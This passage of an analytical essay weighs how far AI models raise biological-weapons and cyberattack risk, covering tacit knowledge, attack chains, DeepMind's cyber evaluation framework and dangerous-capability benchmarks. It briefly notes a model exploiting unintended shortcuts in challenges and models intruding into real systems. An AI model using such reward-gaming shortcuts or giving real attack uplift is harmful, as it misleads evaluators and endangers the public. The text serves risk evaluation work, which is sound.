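Ackerman and colleagues point out that testing is awkward because the questions that would help a low-skilled attacker may be almost identical to those an ordinary beginner asks. A state programme's questions would be easier to recognise as unusual because they would be about cutting-edge techniques.

### The case that know-how is the main barrier

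Much of the disagreement about the laboratory stages concerns tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, made the best-known case for its importance in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes led her to this view. She argues that analysts wrongly assessed biological weapons as they would nuclear weapons, by focusing on access to material and technology. Because biological equipment is dual use and commercially available, these analysts concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make.

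In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley applies the argument to AI. She starts from the premise that a written procedure contains only what its author could put into words. Scientists may do something essential without knowing that they do it, so they could not write it down.

She adds that a team builds up some of this knowledge collectively, so no single member fully has it, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations also develop habits that help or hinder learning. One person with an excellent adviser would therefore still lack much of what a working group knows.

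Written procedures also have to be adapted to each laboratory, because a difference in water, equipment, ingredients or staff can make them fail. According to Ouagrham-Gormley, a novice cannot make these adjustments or tell whether a model's suggestions are wrong. An expert could judge the suggestions better but would still have to test them in the laboratory.

Her last premise is that each stage requires different skills and someone has to make the stages work together. An agent can deteriorate or become contaminated between stages, and both the American and Soviet programmes at times had contamination problems they could not overcome. If all these premises hold, a better source of written advice leaves the main barrier largely in place.

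Her strongest evidence comes from the Soviet programme. An institute in Russia designed two weapons, and other facilities received detailed procedures and samples so that they could produce them. Their staff lacked knowledge that they gained only when the original designers came to work alongside them. In Kazakhstan, production took five years. Adapting the procedure to the site required three additional years of experiments, and the resulting weapon still differed from the original.

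The Kazakhstan case is good evidence that documents alone can fail, even between professional facilities within one programme. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the staff had a fixed set of documents, whereas a model can answer follow-up questions about why something went wrong. The staff were also trying to produce a weapon for a state, and a small group might settle for a much less capable one. But they had advantages that a lone attacker would lack, including trained colleagues and a purpose-built site.

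Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a non-state effort. Righetti estimates that it spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, out of a net worth of at least $500 million. By comparison, South Africa spent an estimated $30 million and Iraq $80 million on their biological programmes. Aum's figure also covers other weapons, but lack of money was evidently not the main reason its biological efforts failed. The failure is consistent with the tacit-knowledge argument but does not prove it, because secrecy, poor management and bad decisions could each produce the same result.

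These causes may also be hard to separate. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert programmes often start with little relevant expertise, and that the need to avoid detection then leads them to organise in ways that hinder learning. She adds that the prospect of an inspection or police activity could make the Iraqi, Soviet and Aum programmes stop work or move equipment. Secrecy is therefore a separate task that also makes the laboratory work harder. An assessor who estimates the chance of success at each separately and multiplies the two may overestimate the overall chance, since the laboratory estimate probably assumes that people can work openly.

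### The case that the barrier is lower than it looks

The most direct challenge comes from Brent and McKelvey (2025), *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND, an American research institute, published in December 2025. A version from June of that year had already argued that existing safety assessments wrongly assumed that biological weapons require tacit knowledge, and that they relied on imperfect tests that underestimated the models.

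Brent and McKelvey begin their argument with a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive without the usual training. They use this case and past efforts to document the steps for producing viruses to list the elements that make a technical project succeed. They conclude that language models can describe these elements in words.

They then held conversations with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that the models gave accurate instructions and guidance for a demanding virological procedure. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

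The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work largely alone. But it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, so it provides little evidence about how many people tried something similar and failed. It also concerns chemistry, and living material poses additional problems, such as contamination. The conversations provide evidence about the quality of the advice, but they do not show that a novice who received it could do the work, which Ouagrham-Gormley considers the hardest step.

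The Belfer Center at Harvard expects models and open-source biological tools to help people replace tacit knowledge that once took decades to acquire. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* adds that formal barriers to training with dangerous viruses have kept the number of capable people small. If a model can teach some of the same skills, it weakens this filter. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, takes the opposite view and stresses muscle memory and sense memory, which people learn from a mentor at the bench and which current AI training does not capture.

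### Where they disagree on fact

Some of this dispute is about the word "tacit", which can describe knowledge that nobody has written down or knowledge that nobody could write down. An experienced technician may know that a certain step often fails on humid days but never have mentioned it in print. A model that has learned this from scattered sources can pass it on, but it cannot pass on the technician's steady hand.

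OpenAI's trial shows how easily the meanings of "tacit knowledge" get confused. Its graders scored written answers partly on whether they contained all the tacit information needed for the key steps. Under Ouagrham-Gormley's stricter definition, a written answer cannot contain tacit knowledge. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* likewise treats hard-to-find practical know-how as at least partly testable with written questions. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge can become explicit when scientists work side by side and talk, but she objects to analysts who treat all tacit knowledge as if it were this kind.

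Nobody has measured how much of the necessary know-how is impossible to put into words, and the proportion probably differs between procedures. Better models should lower the barrier a good deal if most of this know-how simply hasn't been written down, but much less if success depends heavily on hands-on skill and teamwork.

The two sides also disagree about whether a beginner can recover from bad advice. Ouagrham-Gormley cites experiments in which AI-generated procedures contained critical errors that a non-expert would miss. Brent and McKelvey found accurate guidance in their test case. These findings can both be true because they concern different models and tasks. Errors should become rarer as models improve, but even if a model is right 95% of the time, a beginner still has to find the remaining errors, which is hard if a failed experiment doesn't show what went wrong.

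They also disagree about which past cases resemble the present threat. A state that wants a reliable weapon in large quantities needs more skills than a small group that would accept an unreliable one. Judging by large programmes may therefore overstate the difficulty for someone with modest aims. A contagious agent would reduce the quantity needed, but the group would still have to make it successfully.

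Controlled experiments with novices in a real laboratory give the best evidence on these questions. Chan and colleagues conclude from the studies so far, including a randomised trial with mid-2025 models, that models help mainly with digital tasks and that tacit knowledge and physical work remain substantial barriers. For now, this supports Ouagrham-Gormley's view of how much advice helps with laboratory work. It does not confirm her broader claim that so much of the knowledge cannot be put into words, because later models may give better advice and novices may need longer to benefit.

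### The whole chain and the value of testing its parts

If physical work limits most attackers, testing what a model knows covers only part of the problem. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) base their criticism of the field on this point in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They describe a sequence that runs from a harmful intention to an idea, then to biological data, a live agent, growth and testing, and finally release. Information helps mostly near the start, but harm occurs only after someone has made a physical agent and released it.

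Much better access to information may therefore change the overall likelihood of an attack very little. Peppin and colleagues found no empirical study that connected such access to the later steps. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They recommend "whole-chain" analysis, in which experts in biology and risk management examine how a model affects every stage, including materials, skills and facilities. Ouagrham-Gormley recommends a similar approach.

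Defenders of knowledge tests can reply that a test can be useful without measuring the whole risk. If a model could not answer questions about one stage last year but now answers most of them, an assessor learns that one obstacle may be shrinking. Knowledge tests also supply some of the stage-by-stage figures needed to analyze the whole chain.

Ackerman and colleagues suggest that the trouble is partly in how testers group their questions. If a model fails 75% of the questions in a large collection, the 25% it answers correctly may still amount to fairly complete instructions for one task, even though the overall score looks reassuring. Testers can also make the opposite mistake and count one underlying improvement many times. Grouping questions by task reveals both problems but doesn't show whether anyone could carry out the task, and the researchers want testers to combine their questions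 with other methods.

The critics' evidence can also become outdated. Peppin and colleagues concluded that current models posed no immediate risk, relying partly on studies of models from 2024 and earlier. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this conclusion, first published in December 2024, with OpenAI's warning in April 2025 that its models were approaching a high level of biological risk. The warning shows how quickly a literature review can fall behind the models it covers, though it is not evidence that anyone could complete the chain. Peppin and colleagues made no claim about future models and wrote that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk.

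Looking at the whole chain can also make a model seem more dangerous, because it includes effects that a biology test would miss. Ackerman and colleagues say that models sometimes gave extensive operational help in their earlier experiments, but they have not published the details, so outsiders cannot check this. They also argue that access to a model may make people more confident and therefore more willing to try.

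### What biological design tools add

Peppin and colleagues wanted assessors to pay more attention to AI models built for biology. These biological design tools learn from data such as protein or DNA sequences. Some predict a molecule's shape or the effect of a change, and others propose new sequences. A chatbot can explain a procedure or help trace a fault, but a design tool produces a design that specialists might otherwise need many rounds of experiments to find.

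This ability matters at a different point in the chain, which in Righetti's scheme is mainly virus discovery. Ackerman and colleagues list modifying the agent as an optional part of production. Someone who wants to copy a known agent may have no use for a design tool, but a skilled group that wants a new agent may find it very useful.

Current tools are still some way from designing a weapon on request. Chan and colleagues distinguish between predicting a structure, improving an existing sequence, designing a working protein, generating a whole genome, making a viable organism and making one with hazardous properties. Success at one level does not imply success at the next. Researchers have produced working viruses that infect bacteria, but no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to laboratory confirmation. Peppin and colleagues add that these tools often incorporate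 little physics and chemistry, and that good biological data are expensive and scattered.

The tools are often easy to get. One survey that Chan and colleagues cite counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. It examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those it rated potentially dangerous were fully open source. As with laboratory equipment, access to these tools does not guarantee the ability to use them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a user often has to choose a suitable tool, prepare its input correctly, write custom scripts, interpret technical output and combine several tools. This takes knowledge of both biology and computing.

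AI agents may spare users much of that work, because they can choose a tool, run it and explain the result in ordinary language. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly carry out some design work by themselves, whereas GPT-4 could only give step-by-step instructions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an agent could lower the barrier without advancing biology, by letting more people use what already exists. Testing a chatbot and a design tool separately could miss this effect, because the agent supplies the skill needed to use them together.

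The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-Enabled Biological Threats* calls the move from design to physical work a significant pinch point, because repeated testing is unavoidable there. A new design may add to that work, since nobody yet knows whether it behaves as predicted. A novice who can barely follow a known procedure might do worse with an original design than with a copy of an existing one.

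Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an AI agent and its tools raise the chance of a successful new design from 5% to 50%. An expert with an 80% chance of completing the physical work goes from a 4% chance of overall success to 40%. A novice with a 2% chance of completing that work goes from 0.1% to 1%. Both chances of overall success grow tenfold, but the expert gains 36 percentage points and the novice gains less than one. The novices' gain could still matter if far more of them tried.

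Automated laboratories could change this assessment by taking over some of the physical work. Chan and colleagues describe a system in which AI agents and a two-armed robot carried out routine cell culture about as well as people did by hand. In such a laboratory, a novice would not need manual skill for the steps the robot performs, but would still need access to the laboratory and its materials, and a procedure that works on its equipment.

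## Malware as one part of a cyberattack

A cyberattack takes place almost entirely on computers, so the attacker needs no manual laboratory skill or laboratory robot. But a model that writes malicious code has done only one of three tasks that public discussion of malware often merges. The other two are making the code work against a real target and running a whole operation.

### Code, a working tool and an operation

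Writing malware requires the ability to program and debug, and some knowledge of operating systems and networks. An ordinary software developer has most of these skills and can check on a spare computer whether the code runs.

Making malware work reliably against a real target is harder than writing it. The attacker has to find out what systems the target uses, adapt the code to them, test it under similar conditions and repair it when something changes. Security software may remove the code, or an update may close the weakness it relies on. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists five obstacles for malware: developing it, avoiding detection, delivering it, keeping it in place and communicating with it. Someone who has written the code may still face the other four.

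Running a cyberattack takes judgement, persuasion and organisation as well as malware. Attackers have to choose a target, research its staff and systems, get in, make sense of an unfamiliar network, decide what to take or damage, and avoid being identified. In a ransomware attack, they also have to negotiate with the victim and collect the money.

Some cyberattacks need little or no malware. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes malware from tools, which include commercial programs and utilities built into the operating system. Attackers also log in with real employees' accounts. A model could therefore help with much of an attack without writing any malware, and even if it writes malware well, the user may still have to do most of the work.

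### The seven stages of an attack

The best-known list of stages comes from three researchers at Lockheed Martin, an American defence company. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted the military idea of a "kill chain", a sequence that fails if any one link fails. Their version for computer intrusions has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
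2. Weaponization: the attacker packages a malicious program with a way to exploit a weakness.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets this package to the target.
4. Exploitation: a software weakness or a person's mistake lets the code run.
5. Installation: the code gains a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the affected system connects to the attacker, who can now direct it.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals data, causes damage or moves on to other systems.

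Hutchins and colleagues designed the chain for defenders. An intruder has to get through every stage, so blocking any one stage stops the attempt. A defender who detects an intruder at a late stage knows the earlier stages succeeded and can work backwards to find out how.

The chain also shows why good malware does not amount to an attack. A previously unknown weakness may get the intruder through the exploitation stage, but Hutchins and colleagues point out that this helps little if the intruder reuses tools the defender already recognises and blocks at another stage.

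### Tactics and techniques

MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK. It separates tactics, which are the attacker's immediate goals, from techniques, which are the ways of achieving them. For example, staying inside a network is a tactic, and using a valid account is one technique for it. Many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. A procedure is the specific way a particular attacker carried out a technique or sub-technique.

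Each tactic has several techniques, and one technique can serve more than one tactic. The catalogue is therefore a list of options more than a sequence of steps. An attacker may skip some tactics and return to others many times, for instance when exploring one system after another.

MITRE sometimes divides a tactic after deciding that it combines different goals. In April 2026, it split "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Hiding from security tools and disabling them both help an attacker, but they take different skills and leave different traces.

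The first public version of MITRE ATT&CK, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE reports that in the version current in October 2026, the part covering company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. That version also added techniques that use AI and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Much of the growth since 2015 reflects wider coverage and reorganisation, so the totals do not measure how much more attackers can do.

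ATT&CK also depends on what defenders have noticed and reported. Strom and colleagues warn that it doesn't list every way to attack software, and that nobody should treat it as a checklist. An assessor who tests a model only on catalogued techniques could miss a new one.

### How Google DeepMind built its framework

AI developers now use such lists to plan their tests. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the techniques and the stages of the attack chain, and to identify bottlenecks where AI could give uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a detailed method for doing this.

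They began with records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had collected from over 20 countries. Attackers had asked for help with tasks such as researching organisations, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive and finding sensitive documents in large collections. The records include only attempts that Google could observe. Because they cover attempts to use AI rather than successful attacks, they are better evidence of what attackers want from a model than of what attackers gain from it.

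Using these records and databases of past incidents, the researchers chose seven typical attack chains that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing, which tricks people with false messages
- malware
- denial of service, which overloads a system until it stops responding
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which abuses a website's access to its database
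- zero-day attacks, which exploit a weakness that defenders don't yet know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious scripts in web pages

These chains overlap, since a phishing message can deliver malware. Malware still has its own entry, with its own bottlenecks.

To find the bottlenecks, the researchers used detailed reconstructions of real attacks from Mandiant, Google's security business. They also asked ten security experts at Google to estimate the cost of repeating 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts assumed that a Google specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. They estimated the working days and direct expenses for each stage, and the researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

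| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |

Preparation was expensive, and an attack had two or three bottlenecks on average. But these averages are not robust. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500. For six of the attacks, only one expert made the original estimate, although a second then commented on it.

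A bottleneck here is a stage that takes a lot of effort, which is not always the stage most likely to stop a particular person. A Google specialist may find preparing an exploit slow but routine, while a beginner may never manage it. A stage that takes little effort can also end the attack if the attacker gets it wrong. The survey is therefore more useful for estimating how much effort AI could save a skilled team than for judging whether it could turn a novice into an attacker.

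### The tests and the cost score

The researchers next tested a model on skills that mattered at the bottlenecks, using 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that tests AI systems. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text by solving a security problem. Some tested one narrow skill, while others required several skills in a simulated network. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge.

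Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, the model tested for the 2025 paper, solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy, 4 of the 28 medium and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It often made small errors in commands, fell back on generic strategies or kept trying minor variations of a failed approach.

The model solved 40% of the challenges on operational security (staying hidden), 30% on malware development, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting weaknesses. Each figure comes from a small set of challenges, and different attacks need different mixes of skills, so multiplying the four figures, which gives less than 0.1%, would not give a reliable estimate of the model's chance of completing an attack.

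The researchers say that staying hidden matters mainly at the later stages, such as installation and command and control. The experts attributed only about 10% of the average cost to these two stages combined, so even fully automating them would save a skilled team little. Automation could still matter a great deal to an attacker whom defenders would otherwise catch, because the survey's cost estimates left out the consequences of getting caught.

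Rodriguez and colleagues propose to measure how long a model takes to complete a task, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task against other targets. The last step is to combine the results into a "cost differential score", which would be higher the more the model could reduce an attacker's costs. They compare this to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods, except that the basket contains typical attacks.

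A simple version for one attack would be

saving = s1r1 + s2r2 + … + s7r7

where each s is a stage's share of the original cost and each r is the fraction of that stage's cost that AI removes. If AI halved the cost of reconnaissance and weaponization and changed nothing else, the average shares in the table would give a saving of about 28%. An assessor could then average the savings over all the attacks in the basket, giving more weight to common ones.

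The paper gives the share of challenges solved and a coloured chart of possible cost reductions, but no final score and no rule for converting solved challenges into money saved. That conversion is the hardest part, because a model that solves a challenge might save an expert ten minutes or ten days.

### Why the measure is reduced cost

Skilled and well-funded groups already carry out serious cyberattacks, so testing only whether AI makes a new kind of attack possible could miss most of the danger. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main risk is that AI will greatly reduce the time, money or expertise needed for the demanding stages of an attack. Finding an unknown weakness, for instance, can take an expert months. If AI shortens that work, more people can attempt it, and those who already do it can attack more often.

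The costs of the stages add, whereas their chances of success multiply under the product rule. If weaponization accounts for 36% of the cost and AI makes it free, the attack still costs 64% of what it did, but a budget that paid for ten attempts now pays for fifteen. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 40% to 54%, even though the attacker is no better at any stage.

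The two effects can also combine. The average cost of a successful attack is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt by 30% and doubles its chance of success, the average cost of a successful attack falls by 65%.

Still, cost does not fully measure ability. A beginner who cannot do a stage without AI has no meaningful baseline cost for it. A score based on past attacks could also miss a kind of attack that nobody has tried.

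Google DeepMind has kept the aim of measuring cost reduction but changed the tests. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) groups the necessary abilities into four skills: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and operational security. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the original set, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It used unintended shortcuts in two of the 11, though experts judged that it could probably have solved both without them.

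The company had also commissioned 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks and cover all seven chains. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. The older challenges tested individual bottleneck tasks, so the gap between the two results fits the distinction between making a tool and running an operation. But the new challenges were also meant to be harder, so the need to combine stages may not explain the whole gap. The result is also almost a year old, and models have since broken into real systems, as in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

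### What digital work does to the product rule

Fast feedback is one of several features that make a long chain of steps more likely to succeed in a cyberattack than in a biological weapons effort. Suppose a project has five steps, each with an independent 0.6 chance of success, so the whole project has a 0.08 chance. A programmer who sees each failure immediately and can try every step up to three times raises the chance per step to 0.94 and the chance of completing the project to 0.72. People in a laboratory may learn only at the end that something went wrong, without knowing where. If they have to repeat all five steps each time, three complete attempts give them only a 0.22 chance of success.

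Fast feedback helps testers too. In biology, by contrast, Google DeepMind says it is an open question how model tests relate to real-world risk, especially where tacit knowledge matters.

Feedback is less reliable outside the attacker's own computer. A faulty program usually produces an error, but an attacker may never learn why a message to a target went unanswered.

Failed attempts also take little time or money. Google DeepMind ran each challenge between 10 and 200 times and counted it as solved if one attempt worked. A model with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt would be counted as solving a challenge about 10% of the time with 10 attempts and 87% of the time with 200. This scoring makes sense for an attacker who can easily try many times, but it would be misleading for a laboratory project in which each attempt takes months and uses up materials.

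An attacker who will accept any victim can repeat the whole chain against many targets. If the chain has a 0.1% chance of succeeding against each of 5,000 independent targets, the attacker has a 99% chance of at least one success. Someone who wants to break into one particular company doesn't have this option.

Attackers can often buy or reuse what they need instead of carrying out a difficult step themselves. A purchased tool that takes over the weakest step raises the chance of completing the whole task as much as an equally reliable colleague would. People can buy laboratory equipment too, but they still need to operate it. The owner of a program can copy it any number of times at almost no cost. However, the seller of a tool may be dishonest, and defenders may already recognise the product.

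Several routes can also lead to the same goal, as ATT&CK's separation of tactics from techniques makes clear. If an attack needs every one of several tactics but only one working technique for each, its chance of success is

P = [1 − (1 − q11)(1 − q12)…] × [1 − (1 − q21)(1 − q22)…] × …

Each bracket stands for one tactic, and each q is the chance that one technique works, assuming techniques succeed or fail independently. If an attack has five tactics and one technique for each, and each technique has a 0.3 chance of working, the attack succeeds 0.2% of the time. With three techniques for each tactic, it succeeds 12% of the time. Biological efforts can also take different routes, but trying another one may require new materials and months of work. Even in computing, techniques are rarely independent, because one good monitoring system may catch all three.

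### Where the comparison fails

These calculations use fixed chances of success, but the chances are not fixed in a cyberattack. Unlike a spoiled laboratory experiment, a failed intrusion can make the next attempt harder, because the defender can learn from it how to stop another.

Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three intrusion attempts by one group over seven months. In December, defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a previously unknown exploit. In March, the intruders repackaged the same exploit and delivered it in a new way, which got past the earlier defences, but the defenders could now block the exploit itself. By June, the defenders had protection at several stages, from weaponization to command and control.

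Suppose an attacker starts with a 10% chance of success per attempt. Ten independent attempts at that rate give a 65% chance of at least one success. If each failure lets the defender halve the attacker's next chance, ten attempts give only a 19% chance.

Hutchins and colleagues conclude that persistent attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders. This holds only if the defender notices failed attempts and responds faster than the attacker can change methods. A small company without security staff may learn nothing from a failed attack. The conclusion also depends on attackers having to reuse tools to keep their costs down. If AI makes it cheaper to change the tools at every stage, attackers will repeat themselves less and defenders will have fewer traces to recognise. Cheaper attacks could therefore increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds.

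A single success rate also doesn't show how much targets differ. Strom and colleagues record which operating systems or applications a technique applies to, and sometimes the software version and access rights it needs. A technique may work every time on one network and never on another. An attacker gains nothing by retrying it on an immune target, but might succeed by moving to a different one. An assessor who measures success on one undefended test network therefore learns little about how the model would perform against a well-defended company, however many times the model repeats the test.

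## Tests of single skills and what they show

Testers who want to know whether a model could help with one stage of a compound task usually have to test it on a harmless stand-in. They first choose a stage where a model's help might matter, such as finding out why an experiment failed. Then they look for a task that needs much the same skill but teaches an attacker nothing useful, such as finding a fault in a common laboratory procedure or in a program the testers wrote themselves. They decide how to score the answers, and they also give the task to people with known training, because a model's score of 60% means little until we know whether specialists get 90% or 20%.

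To judge risk from a test score, the tester has to assume that the model would do as well on other questions of the same kind, that it would show the same skill in real work, and that a person who lacks the skill could use what the model provides. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even when the score is high. A low score can also mislead if the model can do more than it showed on the test.

### Questions about dangerous knowledge

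The best-known public test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) present 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They wanted a test that any researcher could run, because developers had mostly kept their own tests private.

The question-writers used threat models, which describe how an attacker might proceed, to work out what an attacker would need to know. The biological threat model starts with an idea, repeats a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the results, and ends with release. The cyber one follows an attack from reconnaissance to what the intruder does after getting in. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

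They could not publish questions whose answers would help an attacker, so they asked about related knowledge. A question might cover a prerequisite for the dangerous material, a neighbouring topic, or one component of a larger whole. They also removed anything sensitive or subject to US export controls.

Li and colleagues defend testing knowledge mainly on the grounds that a model that does badly on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. They don't claim that a model with a high score is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires.

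This is a reasonable defence, but a low score is less reassuring if the model can look up missing facts on the web. WMDP is also meant to test methods for "unlearning", or removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model. If a developer has removed knowledge with these questions in mind, a low score may only show that the removal worked on the topics in the test. Li and colleagues expect that removing the nearby knowledge will also remove much of the dangerous knowledge, but somebody has to check this for each model.

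A high score may also be weak evidence of uplift. Li and colleagues note that some of the biology questions cover information a low-skilled person could easily find online. Scores need adjusting for guessing too, since it earns 25% on questions with four options. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 55%.

The questions do not cover all stages equally. Li and colleagues wanted to avoid spreading sensitive information, so they added nothing on the release of agents that could cause a pandemic beyond what the questions on historical attacks already covered. Any public test has this problem, because it may be especially risky to publish questions about the stages testers most need to know about.

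### Troubleshooting and choosing what to do next

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is closer to laboratory work. Its 322 questions are about problems that come up in virology experiments, and many include an image. The test-taker must pick all the correct statements from a list, with no partial credit. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialties averaged about 22%. Reported scores for the latest models were 55% to 61% in May 2026.

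The scoring rule makes the difference between models and virologists look bigger than it is, so a score nearly three times as high does not mean that models troubleshoot nearly three times as well. Suppose each question has five statements and a test-taker judges each one independently. Someone who is right about 74% of the statements gets 22% of the questions fully right, and someone who is right about 90% gets 59%. A gap of 16 points in judging single statements thus becomes a gap of 37 points in the score. The model would still be making fewer than half as many mistakes as the virologists, which is a big difference.

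The human baseline is also hard to interpret. A virologist at a desk can't look at the culture again, repeat a step or ask the colleague who did the experiment. These restrictions affect a model less because it normally works from text and images. The comparison is therefore fairest as a measure of written advice, and it may underrate what the virologist could do in a laboratory.

Testers also have to decide which humans to count. The AI company Anthropic made *BioMysteryBench*, a set of 99 data-analysis problems, and called a problem "human-solvable" if at least one of up to five experts got it right, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. A problem can therefore count as human-solvable even if most experts would fail it. If five experts each independently had a 30% chance of solving a problem, at least one would succeed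 83% of the time.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 82.6% of the 76 human-solvable problems and 29.6% of the 23 that no expert had solved. For nearly every problem in the first group, it was right in all five attempts or in none. When it solved a problem in the second group, it usually did so in only one or two attempts. A model that succeeds this rarely is useful mainly to someone who can recognise a correct answer.

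Expert scores are no longer a useful upper limit for some tests. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored higher than every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Once a model has outscored the best expert, comparing the next model with experts can't show whether it is more dangerous.

Models do worse when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests this with 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories working on drugs and genomics. In each task, an AI agent receives everything the laboratory knew at a certain point, except what it decided, and must commit to the next step. Each answer is graded on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the laboratory's actual decision.

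The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 40.8% and 40.5% of the criteria, though Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus about 35. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they showed that they had the knowledge they needed. An experienced user who can give such a hint might therefore get much more out of the same model than a beginner.

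These scores are lower partly because the researchers reworked any task that a model passed too easily. They ran each agent only once per task, so the scores don't show what a user could get by asking several times. An agent may also have lost marks for proposing a sensible experiment that the laboratory had not chosen. But the tasks test whether an agent can judge which of many facts matter, which questions about a single fault do not.

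OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a set of 100 routine tasks with raw laboratory data. OpenAI notes that many older tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. Everyday laboratory work also produces failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations, so a model may read published figures well and still struggle with the data a beginner would have.

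### Writing procedures and using tools

Testers can remove the list of options and ask the model to write a procedure or explain a fault in its own words, so it can't guess from the options or rule out the implausible ones. But someone has to grade the answer, usually against a list of points it should contain. A grader can see that a step is missing, but nobody knows whether the procedure would work until someone tries it.

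Outside readers often can't tell how a developer ran such a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks developers' reports against a list of details they should include. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Developers also reported different versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, so scores under that name may not be comparable.

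Agentic tests go further because the model has to do the work on a computer. SecureBio has had agents write code for a laboratory robot, design proteins with biological AI tools, and train such tools from descriptions in published papers. An agent that describes a tool correctly can still fail these tests if it gives the tool the wrong kind of input or misreads the output.

The results of these tests are harder to interpret than scores on written questions. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model beat all the expert scores on written questions. It also did well on the agentic tasks, but SecureBio called those results less conclusive. An agent may fail a task because it lacks the biological knowledge, because it makes a programming mistake, or because the testers gave it too little time. A pass-or-fail result doesn't show which of these caused the failure, and a user who knows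 no biology might be able to correct the programming mistake or give the agent more time.

### The biological tests of GPT-6.2

The tests OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 in November 2026 show how far developers have moved beyond factual questions. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several of these tests.

One test, called Bio-Probe, measures how well a model predicts the outcomes of experiments. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet published. The model reads about each experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. Using unpublished results protects well against leaked answers, but 21 is a small number. A model that is right 60% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere between about 40% and 80% on 21 independent results.

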